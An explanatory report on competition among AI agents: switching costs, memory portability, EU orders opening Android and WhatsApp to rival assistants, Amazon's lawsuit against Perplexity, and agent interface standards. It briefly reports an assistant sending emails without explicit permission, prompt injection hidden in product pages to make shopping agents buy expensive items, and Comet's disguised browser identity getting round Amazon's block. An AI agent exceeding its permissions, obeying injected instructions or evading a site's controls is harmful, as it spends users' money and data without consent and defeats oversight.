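| Corrections | "Don't shorten my emails to the landlord" | Partly, if the agent saved them |
| Past conversations | Last year's search for a flat | Often, as a download |
| Scheduled tasks | Check the electricity bill every month | As a description only |
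| Permissions | May spend $50 without asking | As a description only |
| Connected accounts | Mailbox, calendar and bank | No |

Connected accounts can't move because each service authorises a particular company's software. Omar's bank, for example, gave a token to his old provider and shouldn't accept it from anyone else. He therefore has to log in to each service again and approve the new agent. This is tedious, but it helps stop anyone with a copied file from getting into his bank account.

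Omar would also lose the benefit of some of what he has learned about the old agent. He lets it spend $50 because he has watched it make sensible purchases for a year, and he knows it tends to mix up two of his colleagues. A new agent may be better overall, but he wouldn't yet know which mistakes to look for.

As a rough example, suppose Omar wants to switch to a better agent. He has eight connected accounts that take three minutes each to authorise again, ten scheduled tasks that take two minutes each to set up, and 60 facts, preferences and corrections that take a minute each to repeat. Switching would take 104 minutes. If the new agent saved him five more minutes a week than the old one, he would recover that time in about five months.

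If he could move 40 of the 60 facts, preferences and corrections automatically, he would recover the time spent switching in about 13 weeks. If he could also move the scheduled tasks and connections, he would recover it in four weeks. A tool that moves only memories can therefore leave the user to do most of the work, especially if the user has many connected accounts.

People may not be willing to wait that long. The search experiment suggests that many would never consider switching, even if it took only a few minutes. Others may switch for reasons unrelated to saving time. According to Nolan, uninstalls of ChatGPT spiked after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, which led to calls for a boycott. These users removed the app despite their chat histories, but most had probably given ChatGPT much less to do than Omar gives his agent.

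### Importing memories from another agent

In early March 2026, Anthropic began promoting a tool for people who want to bring memories to Claude from another assistant. Google offered a very similar one for Gemini in France by early May. The Autorité describes how Claude's works:

1. Omar copies a ready-made request from Claude.
2. He pastes it into his old agent, which replies with what it knows about him.
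3. He copies the reply into Claude's import page.

The tool is simple because both agents can read ordinary language. The two companies don't have to agree on a file format, and the old provider doesn't have to build anything. Anthropic could offer this import without its competitors' help, whereas phone companies needed years of preparation and a regulator's order before customers could keep their numbers when they switched.

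The disadvantage is that the old agent's language model writes the copy and may leave things out or get them wrong, so Omar would have to check it. The copy is also much shorter than the history behind it. If he exchanged 20 messages a day with his agent, at 200 words each, a year's history would be about 1.5 million words, roughly 730 times as long as a 2,000-word summary. Most of the rest is probably useless to a new agent, but a summary could easily omit something that matters only once a year, such as how he files his taxes.

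The Autorité points out that the old provider could also instruct its agent not to answer such requests. It might justify this on security grounds, since anyone who briefly got hold of Omar's phone could use the same request to get a summary of his life. A company that wanted to keep its users could give the same reason, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which motive mattered more.

Imports also happen only once, so if Omar keeps using both agents, a correction he gives to one won't reach the other. The Autorité therefore considers these tools useful for someone who switches agents completely but not for someone who wants to use two together. The old provider also keeps its copy of the data unless Omar deletes it.

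The Autorité does not say how many people have used either tool. Claude gained users quickly in the spring of 2026, and visits from ChatGPT's website to Claude's grew by nearly 50% between April and May. This happened soon after Anthropic promoted its import tool, but also after the calls to boycott ChatGPT and while Anthropic was releasing better models. Many of the new users may have imported nothing. Anthropic could test whether the tool matters by showing it to some new users and not to others, then comparing how many still use Claude three months later.

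Conversation histories are a separate problem. ChatGPT, for example, lets users download theirs as a file. Omar could ask a new agent to search that file for useful facts, and it might find details that a short summary leaves out. But the file would also contain many outdated facts. If he moved in June, his old address might appear far more often than his new one.

### What the law lets users take

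Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets people get a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company and pass it to another company. They can also ask the old company to send it directly if this is technically feasible. The right covers data that a company processes automatically with a person's consent or under a contract with them. That probably includes much of what a rented agent holds.

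In 2017, European data protection authorities advised that "provided" data includes what a company records while someone uses its service, such as a search history, but not conclusions the company draws from it. Omar could therefore ask for the message in which he said he prefers aisle seats. But if the agent inferred this from his always choosing them and saved a note, the provider could argue that Article 20 doesn't cover the note. He could still ask to see it under a separate right of access, but the provider might not supply it in a form that another agent can easily use.

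The Digital Markets Act goes further for the large platforms it covers, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(9) requires gatekeepers to give users, and companies they authorise, free and continuous access to data the users provide or generate on a designated service. This could solve the problem of one-off imports, because two agents could both receive new data as it appeared. The law allows the European Commission to designate virtual assistants, but its first designations, in September 2023, included none.

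Those designations did cover other sources of information about a user, including Instagram and Google Maps, so Omar could authorise a new agent to receive his activity on both. They did not cover Gmail or Microsoft's Outlook.com, although an agent would probably learn more from his mailbox than from his photos.

The Autorité says that the EU's Data Act doesn't cover AI agents as such, but that its rules on changing cloud providers could apply if an agent depends on a cloud service. Companies that responded to the Autorité's consultation thought that the Data Act and the Digital Markets Act could help with portability, but that neither had done so yet.

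Voluntary efforts by companies may fill some of the gap. The Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit whose members include Apple, Google and Meta, maintains software that moves data such as photos directly from one service to another. In 2024 Inflection AI, maker of the chatbot Pi, said it would work with the group to let users export their conversations. A direct transfer is easier than downloading a file and uploading it again, but the receiving company still has to accept the data and use it.

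In the United States, Utah's Digital Choice Act of 2025 gives users rights to move their data, but legislators wrote it for social networks.

The Autorité de la concurrence recommended that companies let users change agent "without significant loss of information or functionality". Companies don't have to follow this advice. It sets a much higher standard than existing import tools meet, because an agent's functions depend on its scheduled tasks and connected accounts as well as its memory. A rule modelled on phone number portability would have to specify which of these must move, in what format and by when. Regulators could start with scheduled tasks and explicit preferences, which are fairly easy to describe in a standard form. Users' corrections would be harder to transfer, because an instruction that improves one agent's work may be unnecessary or confusing for another.

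### Can a new agent learn the same things from email?

People who doubt that memory locks users in can argue that a new agent doesn't need the old one's notes. Omar's mailbox already contains his dentist's name, his daughter's school and several years of flight bookings. A new agent could read all this on its first day and might find useful facts the old agent missed.

Having an agent read all of Omar's email would be fairly cheap. If he has 50,000 emails of about 300 tokens each, the agent would read 15 million tokens. At February 2026 prices, that would cost about $75 with Claude Opus 4.6 or $4 with DeepSeek V3.2. A company that expects to earn money from Omar for several years might pay this to win him as a customer. It could also save money by reading only the last two years of email or skipping newsletters.

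But behaviour is an unreliable guide to preferences. A calendar with no meetings before ten might mean that Omar dislikes early meetings, or that his colleagues start late. His old agent has the reason on record because he complained about it. It also has the suggestions he rejected, whereas his mailbox mostly shows what he accepted. Omar could explain the unclear cases to a new agent, and his answers to ten well-chosen questions might settle the most important ones.

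Email may also become a poorer record of people's choices as they rely more on agents. Omar used to compare hotels by writing to them, and his mailbox still has those messages. If his agent now does this through the hotels' websites, he may receive only a confirmation, while the provider holds the record of which hotels it considered and why he turned them down. After five years, a new agent would find much less evidence of his recent choices in his email than it would today. Providers could preserve that evidence by saving a readable log of the agent's decisions somewhere the user controls, as OpenClaw does with its notes.

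For now, a new agent can probably relearn most of what it needs if its user mainly wants help with email and appointments. That is less likely if the agent also shops, pays bills and handles disputes, because those jobs depend more on permissions and past corrections. Researchers could test this by giving a new agent access to volunteers' mailboxes and comparing its decisions with those of the volunteers' current agents. If volunteers accepted almost as many of the new agent's decisions after a week, memory would be a much smaller barrier to switching than it appears.

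Even then, learning from email would help some competitors more than others. Google already stores the mail, calendars and files of many people who might try its agent. A start-up has to ask those users for access, and normally needs Google's approval to connect its software to Gmail. If a new agent can learn almost everything from a mailbox, users depend less on their old agent's provider and more on whoever controls access to that mailbox. A user could then switch easily from Muse to Gemini, but find it much harder to switch from either of them to a small company's agent.

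## Opening Android and WhatsApp to rival assistants

A small company's agent may be as capable as Google's and still do less on a phone, because whoever controls the operating system decides what other software can access. The European Commission intervened in 2026 to help such companies. In June it ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back into WhatsApp free of charge, and in July it gave Google about a year to open Android to them. The new Android access has not started yet, so its effect on the market is unknown.

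### What an ordinary app can't do

Suppose Lena's flight is late. She wants to text her brother Paul the new arrival time and book a taxi, but her phone is in her pocket and her hands are full. If she uses Gemini, she can say "Hey Google" and ask for both. If she prefers a small company's assistant, she has to take out the phone and open its app. The app may be able to read her email if she has connected her mailbox, but it can't see her screen or operate the taxi app, so it can only tell her what to do.

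The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026) says that Gemini has almost exclusive access to many of the features behind such tasks. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android phone.

Google disputes that rivals are shut out. Its *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* says that assistants already use Android's capabilities safely, with phone makers helping to vet them. *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, a post by two of Google's security managers (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026), says that tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day. But an agent that acts for its user needs much more from the operating system than a chatbot that answers questions. A start-up that wanted deeper access would also have to persuade phone makers one by one.

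### The 11 features

Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act requires Google to give other companies free access to the Android features that its own services use. This is called vertical interoperability, and the Commission's decision of 16 July 2026 specifies how the requirement applies to AI assistants.

| Feature | What a rival assistant could do | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
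| Long press on the home button | Open on top of whatever the user is looking at | No |
| Always-on wake word | Respond to its own name, even with the screen off | No |
| Ambient data | Use live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Centralised app data | Search data that apps store on the phone | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Offer help unasked, such as a booking number during a call | Yes |
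| Structured integration | Use tasks that apps offer, such as "send a message" | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate apps in a separate window, as a person would | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings, such as brightness | Yes |
| Google's on-device models | Use them on the same terms as Google's services | No |
| Other on-device models | Install and run its own models on the phone | No |
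| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Google must offer all this free of charge on every manufacturer's Android phones, and can't reserve it for the user's default assistant. Users have to consent before an assistant gets access. When Google adds a function to one of these features, it must make the function available to rivals at the same time as to its own services.

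Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, says 12 of the 13 features in the Commission's April draft survived, while the Commission counts 11. The difference seems to come from access to Google's own apps, such as Gmail and Calendar. The draft listed this separately, but the Commission now treats it as part of structured integration. The other draft feature missing from the Commission's count would have let any app contribute to Android's proactive suggestions. A rival assistant can still make its own suggestions through context-aware intelligence.

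The final text also gives Google more time and more discretion. The draft had deadlines in early 2027 and no certification. It would also have had Google supply public versions of its monthly progress reports, whereas Google now has to do so only for its final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for more. The main dates are now:

- **1 February 2027:** Google publishes draft terms for certification.
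- **1 May 2027:** Google publishes the final terms and starts accepting applications, each of which must get an answer within four weeks.
- **1 August 2027:** The features must be available, as part of Android 18. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) expects users to start benefiting in July.
- **1 August 2028:** Android 19 must let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

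The decision is legally binding, but the procedure behind it doesn't provide for fines. The Commission would have to open a separate investigation to punish Google for failing to comply.

### Lena's request under the new rules

From August 2027, Lena's request could work like this:

1. She says her assistant's wake word, and it answers although the screen is off.
2. It searches the data on her phone and finds the airline's email with the new arrival time. Her email app must have chosen to share this data.
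3. It sends Paul the time through her messaging app, which offers "send a message" as a task.
4. The taxi app offers no such task, so the assistant opens it in a separate window, enters the address and books the car.
5. Background execution lets it finish while the phone is still in her pocket.

Any app can use the features in the first and last steps, but Google may require certification for the three in between. An uncertified assistant could hear Lena's request and keep running, but might not be able to carry it out. She could get around this by opting out of certification for that assistant on her phone.

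The opt-out is especially useful to people who run their own agents. A hobbyist is unlikely to put a home-made assistant through certification, but could still allow it on one phone. UK open banking's licensing rule has no such exception.

### Who decides which assistants are safe?

Google writes the certification terms, which must be objective and apply equally to all companies. A company can apply to Google or to an independent certifier. Google's own services must meet the same conditions, according to *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (Bologa, 2026).

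Wolters Kluwer argues that this returns much of the control to Google. Google approves the independent certifiers, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously harm users. Some criteria are also vague. An assistant may have to show "advanced reasoning capabilities" and be "adequately hardened" against the risks of AI agents. A company that makes a simple, cheap agent for sorting email might struggle to show advanced reasoning, even if its product is safe.

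The approach also differs from the Commission's March 2025 decision on how Apple must connect iPhones to other companies' devices, which said that a gatekeeper could not decide at its own discretion who benefits from interoperability. Wolters Kluwer suggests that the Commission may now see AI agents as riskier than, for example, another company's headphones. That would be a sensible reason for stricter checks, but it doesn't explain why Google should write them. In UK open banking, the financial regulator decides which companies may connect, and the banks must accept them.

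Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether rivals are getting equal access. Wolters Kluwer's *All for one and one for none* notes that the Apple decision set measurable targets for the speed of one wireless feature, while the April draft for Android described the parts of the wake-word system without setting performance targets for them. The final text also drops some requirements to provide particular programming interfaces and requires the same result instead. This lets Google choose a better technical design, but a rival can test a published interface more easily than it can prove that Gemini responds faster for an unfair reason.

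Other critics want more checks. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a think-tank briefing from April, proposed giving all companies the same access as ordinary apps, but reserving deep system access for those certified under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The final decision is closer to this proposal than the draft was, although it uses Google's certification terms.

Bologa wants the terms to include tests of how assistants behave. An assistant that moves meetings, for example, should be tested with a malicious invitation, an attempt to send data to an unapproved service, and a user who withdraws access to the calendar. Certifiers and the Commission would see which safeguards failed, and Gemini would be tested in the same way. Bologa cites a researcher who reported in *Nature* that ChatGPT had sent emails from their account without explicit permission, after they had told it only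 to "continue". Such tests would be fairer to small companies than judging them by reputation, because a start-up with a careful product could pass in its first year.

### Google's objections and appeal

Kleidermacher and Liderman welcome the certification process but say it has serious gaps:

- Any app can ask for live access to the microphone, camera and screen without certification. Malware could use this to spy on people.
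- A scammer could talk someone into using the opt-out, and then operate the apps on their phone.
- Prompt injection, which OpenClaw's users also face, could do more harm if the assistant has deep access to the phone.
- Independent certifiers could admit an assistant without any oversight by Google, which wants the final say.

The Commission answers that rivals get only the microphone and screen access Google has, with the same requirements for consent and for making users aware of it. It declined Google's request to restrict these features, though Google can ask again, according to Bologa. Consent works less well when people don't understand what they are agreeing to, and they may not if an assistant asks for ten permissions in a row or a criminal on the phone is telling them what to press.

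Google's objection to the opt-out is therefore its strongest one on security. A one-day delay before the opt-out takes effect might stop many scams, because a scammer needs the victim to act before having second thoughts. It might also cause little inconvenience to anyone else, since the people the opt-out helps most, such as hobbyists, are usually in no hurry. Google would probably have to show that the delay was necessary, because the decision forbids needless friction.

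The objection to independent certifiers is weaker if Wolters Kluwer has read the rules correctly, because Google would then approve the certifiers and could suspend dangerous assistants. Google might not review each assistant itself, but independent certification is largely meant to give that job to someone else.

Kleidermacher and Liderman also cite worldwide scam losses of $442 billion in a year. That figure shows that fraud is a huge problem, but not how much worse the new access would make it. Twelve security specialists signed their call for more consultation with experts. Several work for testing and certification companies, which know the subject well but could gain business from stricter checks.

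On 29 September 2026 Google said it had appealed, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* reported. The case is before the EU's General Court, and Google argues that the decision weakens privacy safeguards and creates security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend the deadlines, so Google still has to publish draft certification terms by February.

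### Apple's position

Apple has the same general duty for the iPhone, but the Commission has not yet specified what that duty requires for AI assistants. CNN's *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU* (2026) reported that Apple announced in June 2026 that it would not launch its new Siri on iPhones and iPads in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act. iPhone owners in the EU therefore have neither the new Siri nor rival assistants with similar access.

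In its response to the Android draft, Apple (2026) said that applying the same measures to iOS would be "fundamentally incompatible" with how it designs products. It also argued that the Commission was relying too heavily on user consent and making companies give away technology that had cost billions of dollars to develop. The final decision partly addresses the objection about consent by adding certification.

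Apple proposes a trusted agent within the operating system that would stand between rival assistants and the user's data. Lena's assistant would ask Apple's agent to find the arrival time and send it to Paul. The agent would check that this matched Lena's request and then do it, without letting the assistant search all her email. This would limit the damage from a malicious or hijacked assistant.

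The disadvantage is that every rival would depend on Apple's agent to understand its requests and carry them out well. An assistant that can't see Lena's email also can't find useful information in it that she didn't ask for. Apple says rivals could still compete on the quality of their AI and that users would have equivalent ways to open them. Access would be equal only if the new Siri also had to go through the same agent, with the same limits.

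### Assistants inside WhatsApp

AI companies can reach people through WhatsApp without having them install another app. They can connect an assistant through the business interface that many companies use to answer customers, and users can then message it as they would a friend. Because the assistant has its own WhatsApp account, it doesn't need the links between messaging services that the EU also requires of WhatsApp.

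In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to exclude general-purpose AI assistants from this interface. The new terms took effect in January 2026 and left Meta AI as the only assistant on WhatsApp, according to National Technology News' *EU orders Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp*. Three small companies had complained to the Commission: the Californian maker of the assistant Poke, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish rival (The News International's *EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026)).

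Italy's competition authority acted first, ordering Meta in December 2025 to suspend the new terms in Italy while it investigated. The Commission opened its own investigation that month and sent Meta formal objections in February, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). On 4 March Meta let rivals back in for a fee. The Commission considered the fee as bad as the ban, and in April it announced that it intended to restore access, according to EUbusiness' *Meta must restore access to WhatsApp to AI rivals says EU*.

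The Commission's order followed on 9 June. It gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025, according to Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants*. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual revenue. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029 (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

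Meta said it would appeal, complaining that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid product for free while ordinary European businesses subsidised them. The complaint is reasonable about OpenAI, which could afford to pay, but less convincing about the start-ups that brought the case, because an assistant exchanges far more messages with each user than a shop does. At a hypothetical fee of five cents per reply, a user who received 20 replies a day would cost the start-up $30 a month, about twice what a cheap language model cost in the OpenClaw example. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called Meta's actual fee "not economically sustainable for competitors", but gave no figures.

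The Commission has since published its full decision, in which it rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified keeping them out and that the fee had restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. In late 2026 the order was still provisional because the Commission had not decided whether Meta broke the law. Ribera said she hoped to settle the case within three years (European Commission, 2026).

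*A rare show of force* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Houthoff, describes interim measures as a powerful tool that the Commission has seldom used. Ordinary competition cases can take a decade to produce a remedy, which is why Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, favours rules that apply in advance, such as those for Android. But the competition case against Meta was much faster. Meta only had to reopen an existing interface, while Google has to build new ones and agree on who may use them.

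### Limits of the two orders

Both orders apply only in Europe, which may discourage companies from using the new access. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a blog post that strongly criticises the Android decision, predicts that Google will most likely build everything the decision requires and no major assistant will use it. It points out that Apple had to allow other companies' browser engines on European iPhones, but none has appeared, because the EU market alone doesn't justify building a special browser.

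The comparison is worth taking seriously, especially as only two small messengers have connected to WhatsApp. But adding European features to an existing assistant may be much less work than maintaining a separate browser engine, and the companies that complained about WhatsApp clearly wanted access to it. Daring Fireball also predicts that new Android AI features will arrive late or never in the EU, which seems plausible after Apple decided to withhold Siri there.

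Even if rivals use the new access, Lena's phone may still come with Gemini as its assistant. The decision lets manufacturers preinstall apps, choose the default assistant and charge for that position, and earlier evidence from search engines suggests many people never change a default. WhatsApp users have to hear about an assistant before they can message it. Neither order transfers to a new agent the memories, scheduled tasks and connected accounts that make the old one hard to leave.

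In the earlier example from the share model, a rival is better than the phone maker's agent by 0.1 but loses 0.2 for lack of access. With no network effect and t = 1, opening the system would raise the rival's share from 45% to 55% if everybody chose afresh. If everybody started with the phone maker's assistant, with a switching cost of 0.5, the rival's share would rise from 20% to 30%.

The rivals that gain may also be large companies. Meta can use the new Android access for Muse, and OpenAI for ChatGPT. Both can afford to prepare for certification and to maintain features for a single region. The Android decision could therefore weaken Google's advantage on its own phones while most users still choose among the same few companies.

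## Agents' access to websites and the standards they use

Even an agent with full access to a phone can't buy anything from a shop that turns it away. Suppose Rosa asks her agent to reorder printer ink. There are two ways for it to do this:

- **Through the ordinary website.** The agent reads the shop's pages and presses its buttons, as Rosa would. The shop doesn't have to build anything or agree to anything.
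- **Through an interface for agents.** The shop offers a connection that sends prices and stock as data and accepts orders the same way. This is faster and more reliable, but the shop decides who may connect.

Marro and Torr's argument that agents will break down walled gardens depends heavily on the first route, because an agent that can use any website doesn't need the site owner's cooperation. Amazon has spent more than a year trying to keep such agents out of its store.

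### Amazon's complaint against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI start-up, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It runs on the user's computer, much like Chrome, and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. If Rosa asks it to buy ink on Amazon, it works like this:

1. Comet opens Amazon's website on her computer, where she is logged in.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
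3. The servers send back the next step, such as which button to press.
4. The Assistant carries out that step in the browser and repeats the process until it is done.

A browser normally identifies itself to each website with a line of text called a user-agent string. Amazon requires agents to identify themselves, but Perplexity's browser, Comet, looked like Chrome. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reported that, according to the complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string to avoid the block. Perplexity had an obvious reason not to identify Comet, because Amazon could have blocked it once it was identified.

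In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet and to respect Amazon's decisions about agents in its store. Amazon sued a few days later, arguing that trespass is just as unlawful when it involves "code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called the legal threat bullying and a danger to user choice.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. Under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year. The district judge found that Perplexity probably had the customer's permission, but not Amazon's, to enter the account. On 9 March 2026, she granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Comet's agent out of Amazon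 while the case continued. The appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### Why the appeals court lifted the injunction

On 4 August 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction altogether. The decision, which Judge Milan Smith explained in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when Comet shops on its site.

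Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, arguing that when Safari fills in a customer's address and card number at checkout, nobody would say that Apple had entered Amazon's computers. Amazon replied that Perplexity is responsible for what the Assistant does, because the Assistant decides what to do next using instructions from Perplexity's servers.

Neither side had a close precedent. Amazon cited a 2016 case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, a company that had messages sent through its users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. But the court had assumed, without discussing it, that Power accessed Facebook's computers. Perplexity cited a case about a browser extension that copied data Facebook had already sent to its users. Smith thought the Assistant did more than that, because it moves around the site.

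The judges therefore started from the wording of the law, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. That means a person or a company, not a tool like the Assistant. The Supreme Court has defined access as entering a computer system. Perplexity receives screenshots from Rosa's computer and sends instructions to it, but it doesn't communicate directly with Amazon's servers, so it is Rosa who enters them, with the Assistant's help.

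Smith also urged caution because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and courts resolve real ambiguities in such laws in favour of the accused. If Perplexity were violating the CFAA by accessing Amazon, its users might be guilty of helping, and Smith doubted that Congress meant to make people criminals for shopping with an agent.

EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, welcomed this as a commonsense reading of the law. But Amazon's argument isn't weak. The district judge had called the case close, and an agent that chooses its own steps is less like autofill than Perplexity suggested. The decision is more convincing as a refusal to stretch a hacking law than as a general account of who is responsible for an agent. Smith acknowledged these limits, leaving open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds and whether different facts could show that it controls the Assistant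 closely enough to enter Amazon's servers itself.

### Where the agent runs

The reasoning may protect some designs better than others. Comet loads Amazon's pages on the user's own computer. An OpenClaw user who runs the agent and its browser at home is in a similar position, even if a rented model chooses each step. But Meta's Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's data centres, so Meta's computer contacts Amazon.

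Meta could still argue that the user is the one shopping and that Muse is only a tool. But it couldn't claim that its servers never communicate with Amazon's. If later courts treat this difference as important, self-hosting an agent will have a legal advantage over renting one, which would be unusual among the cases so far.

### The rest of the litigation

On 18 August, Amazon asked the court to reconsider. It argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue actions by powerful agents, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

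The case then went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. New evidence of this kind could matter a lot, because the August decision applied only to the facts the judges had before them.

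The judges had allowed for the change to contract law. Smith wrote in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through the terms its users accept. Rosa agreed to those terms when she opened her account. If they forbid unidentified agents, she may be breaking a contract by using one, even though nobody is breaking the hacking law.

### Amazon blocks Muse

Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, and Meta declined. On the evening of 20 September, less than two weeks after Muse's launch, Amazon began blocking Muse without waiting for a court. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use.

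Amazon gave several reasons, which Constantin collected from different news reports:

- Meta never told Amazon that Muse would use its store.
- Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing.
- It appears to capture and store customers' login details.
- It copies data from their accounts.
- It bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's pages, so people see products that don't reflect their shopping history.

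Meta had already addressed the point about login details when it launched Muse, saying that users' passwords go into secure storage and the agent can use them without seeing them. Both companies could be right, since Meta's system may hold a password that Muse's language model never receives. This would protect Rosa's password if someone tricked the model into revealing information, but she would still have to trust Meta to secure the storage.

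Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), so its efforts are not limited to start-ups.

### No duty to let agents in

The August decision is consistent with the Muse block. The court decided that Amazon probably couldn't use a hacking law to ban Comet, but it didn't order Amazon to serve Comet's users. Amazon remains free to detect agents and refuse them.

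Under open banking, UK banks must give access to licensed companies that their customers approve. American shops have no similar obligation, so a shop can refuse to deal with whichever agent Rosa chooses.

Without such a duty, websites like Amazon may keep blocking agents, and the agents' makers may keep finding ways around the blocks. Perplexity got around Amazon's block in less than a day in August 2025, but it has a team of engineers. A hobbyist's agent might stop working for weeks until a volunteer fixed it. However, a home agent that uses an ordinary browser and a home internet connection is harder to spot than thousands of virtual machines in one company's data centre, because it looks a lot like its owner.

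Amazon can also act against its customers, for example by suspending the accounts of people who keep using a forbidden agent. That threat would be powerful against someone with years of orders and digital purchases in their account, but Amazon may be reluctant to carry it out because it would lose sales.

### Amazon's case for control

Some of Amazon's security concerns are reasonable. Prompt injection is a particular problem in a store where anyone can write a product review. A seller could hide an instruction in a product page that tells agents to buy the most expensive version. If 5,000 customers then ask for refunds, Amazon has to handle the requests. It can investigate faster if it knows which agent placed each order, which is harder to tell when agents pretend to be Chrome.

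However, the evidence Amazon presented in court was thin. Perplexity said that it had dealt with the risks other researchers found in Comet, and that Amazon's expert couldn't fully reproduce them. Only one of the risks in the expert's statement involved a shopping website, which wasn't Amazon. Smith said the statement gave some support to Amazon's concerns but called the company's cyber-risk argument weak.

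Amazon also argued that Comet could hurt its relationship with customers. Comet might not pick the best price or delivery option, and Amazon worries that shoppers will blame Amazon. Smith found this too speculative to justify an injunction, since people who choose to use an agent may well blame the agent. The Autorité de la concurrence takes a related problem more seriously, which is that shops lose information about how people browse and compare products when they buy through an agent. This could make the shops' own service worse. AI agents currently account for less than 5% of traffic to shopping sites, but the Autorité says this could reach 20–25% by 2030. A shop with that much agent traffic would depend on how agents rank it.

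Amazon also has a financial reason to keep agents out. It earned $68 billion from advertising last year, around 10% of its revenue, according to TechSpot. Much of this comes from sellers who pay to appear near the top of search results. Rosa might notice a sponsored ink cartridge and buy it, but her agent may choose the cheapest one that fits her printer. Amazon has also launched its own shopping agents. These interests are a good reason not to let Amazon alone decide which agents are safe, though they don't show that its security concerns are insincere.

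Amazon's spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity compares an agent to an employee hired by the customer, according to CX Dive. The delivery comparison fits an agent company that takes a commission and decides which shops people see, while the employee comparison fits an agent that does only what its user wants. Muse and Comet could become either kind of agent, depending on how their makers earn money.

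A compromise would require agents to identify themselves and allow shops to refuse them only for a specific reason, such as fraud. Under present rules, agents that identify themselves are the easiest to block, so their makers have little reason to disclose them.

### What the standards do

Agents would have less need to imitate people if shops and other services offered interfaces designed for them. Companies have introduced several standards for such interfaces since late 2024.

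| Standard | What it lets an agent do | Launched by |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Use another service's data and functions | Anthropic, November 2024 |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Give a task to another company's agent | Google, April 2025 |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | Place an order with a shop and pay for it | OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, September 2025 |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Prove what its user authorised it to buy | Google, September 2025 |
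| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Discover what a shop's system can do, then order from it | Google with Shopify and several retailers, January 2026 |

MCP is the most general of these. Suppose the ink shop wants to support it:

1. The shop runs a program called an MCP server. It lists functions such as "search products" and "check an order", each with a description in ordinary language.
2. Rosa connects her agent to the shop. If it needs her account, she logs in on the shop's own page, and the shop gives the agent a token with limited permissions, much as a bank does in open banking.
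3. The agent's language model reads the list and picks a function. The agent sends the request.
4. The server returns the answer as text or data.

A shared standard saves developers a lot of work. If 20 agents each needed a custom connection to 1,000 services, developers would have to build 20,000 connections. With MCP, each agent and service needs to support the standard only once, for a total of 1,020 implementations. This helps small agents most, because few services would build a custom connection for them.

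A2A is for communication between agents. For example, Rosa's agent could ask a courier company's agent to arrange a delivery. The courier's agent, which publishes a description of its skills, would accept the task, perhaps ask whether a neighbour can sign for the parcel, and report back hours later. Neither company has to reveal how its agent works.

The commerce standards cover how agents spend money. Under ACP, the shop remains the seller and handles delivery and returns. The agent gives the shop a payment token that works only there and up to a set amount, so it never shares Rosa's card number. AP2 adds digitally signed records of what she approved. If she asked for one cartridge and twelve arrive, these records can help show whether she, the agent or the shop made the mistake.

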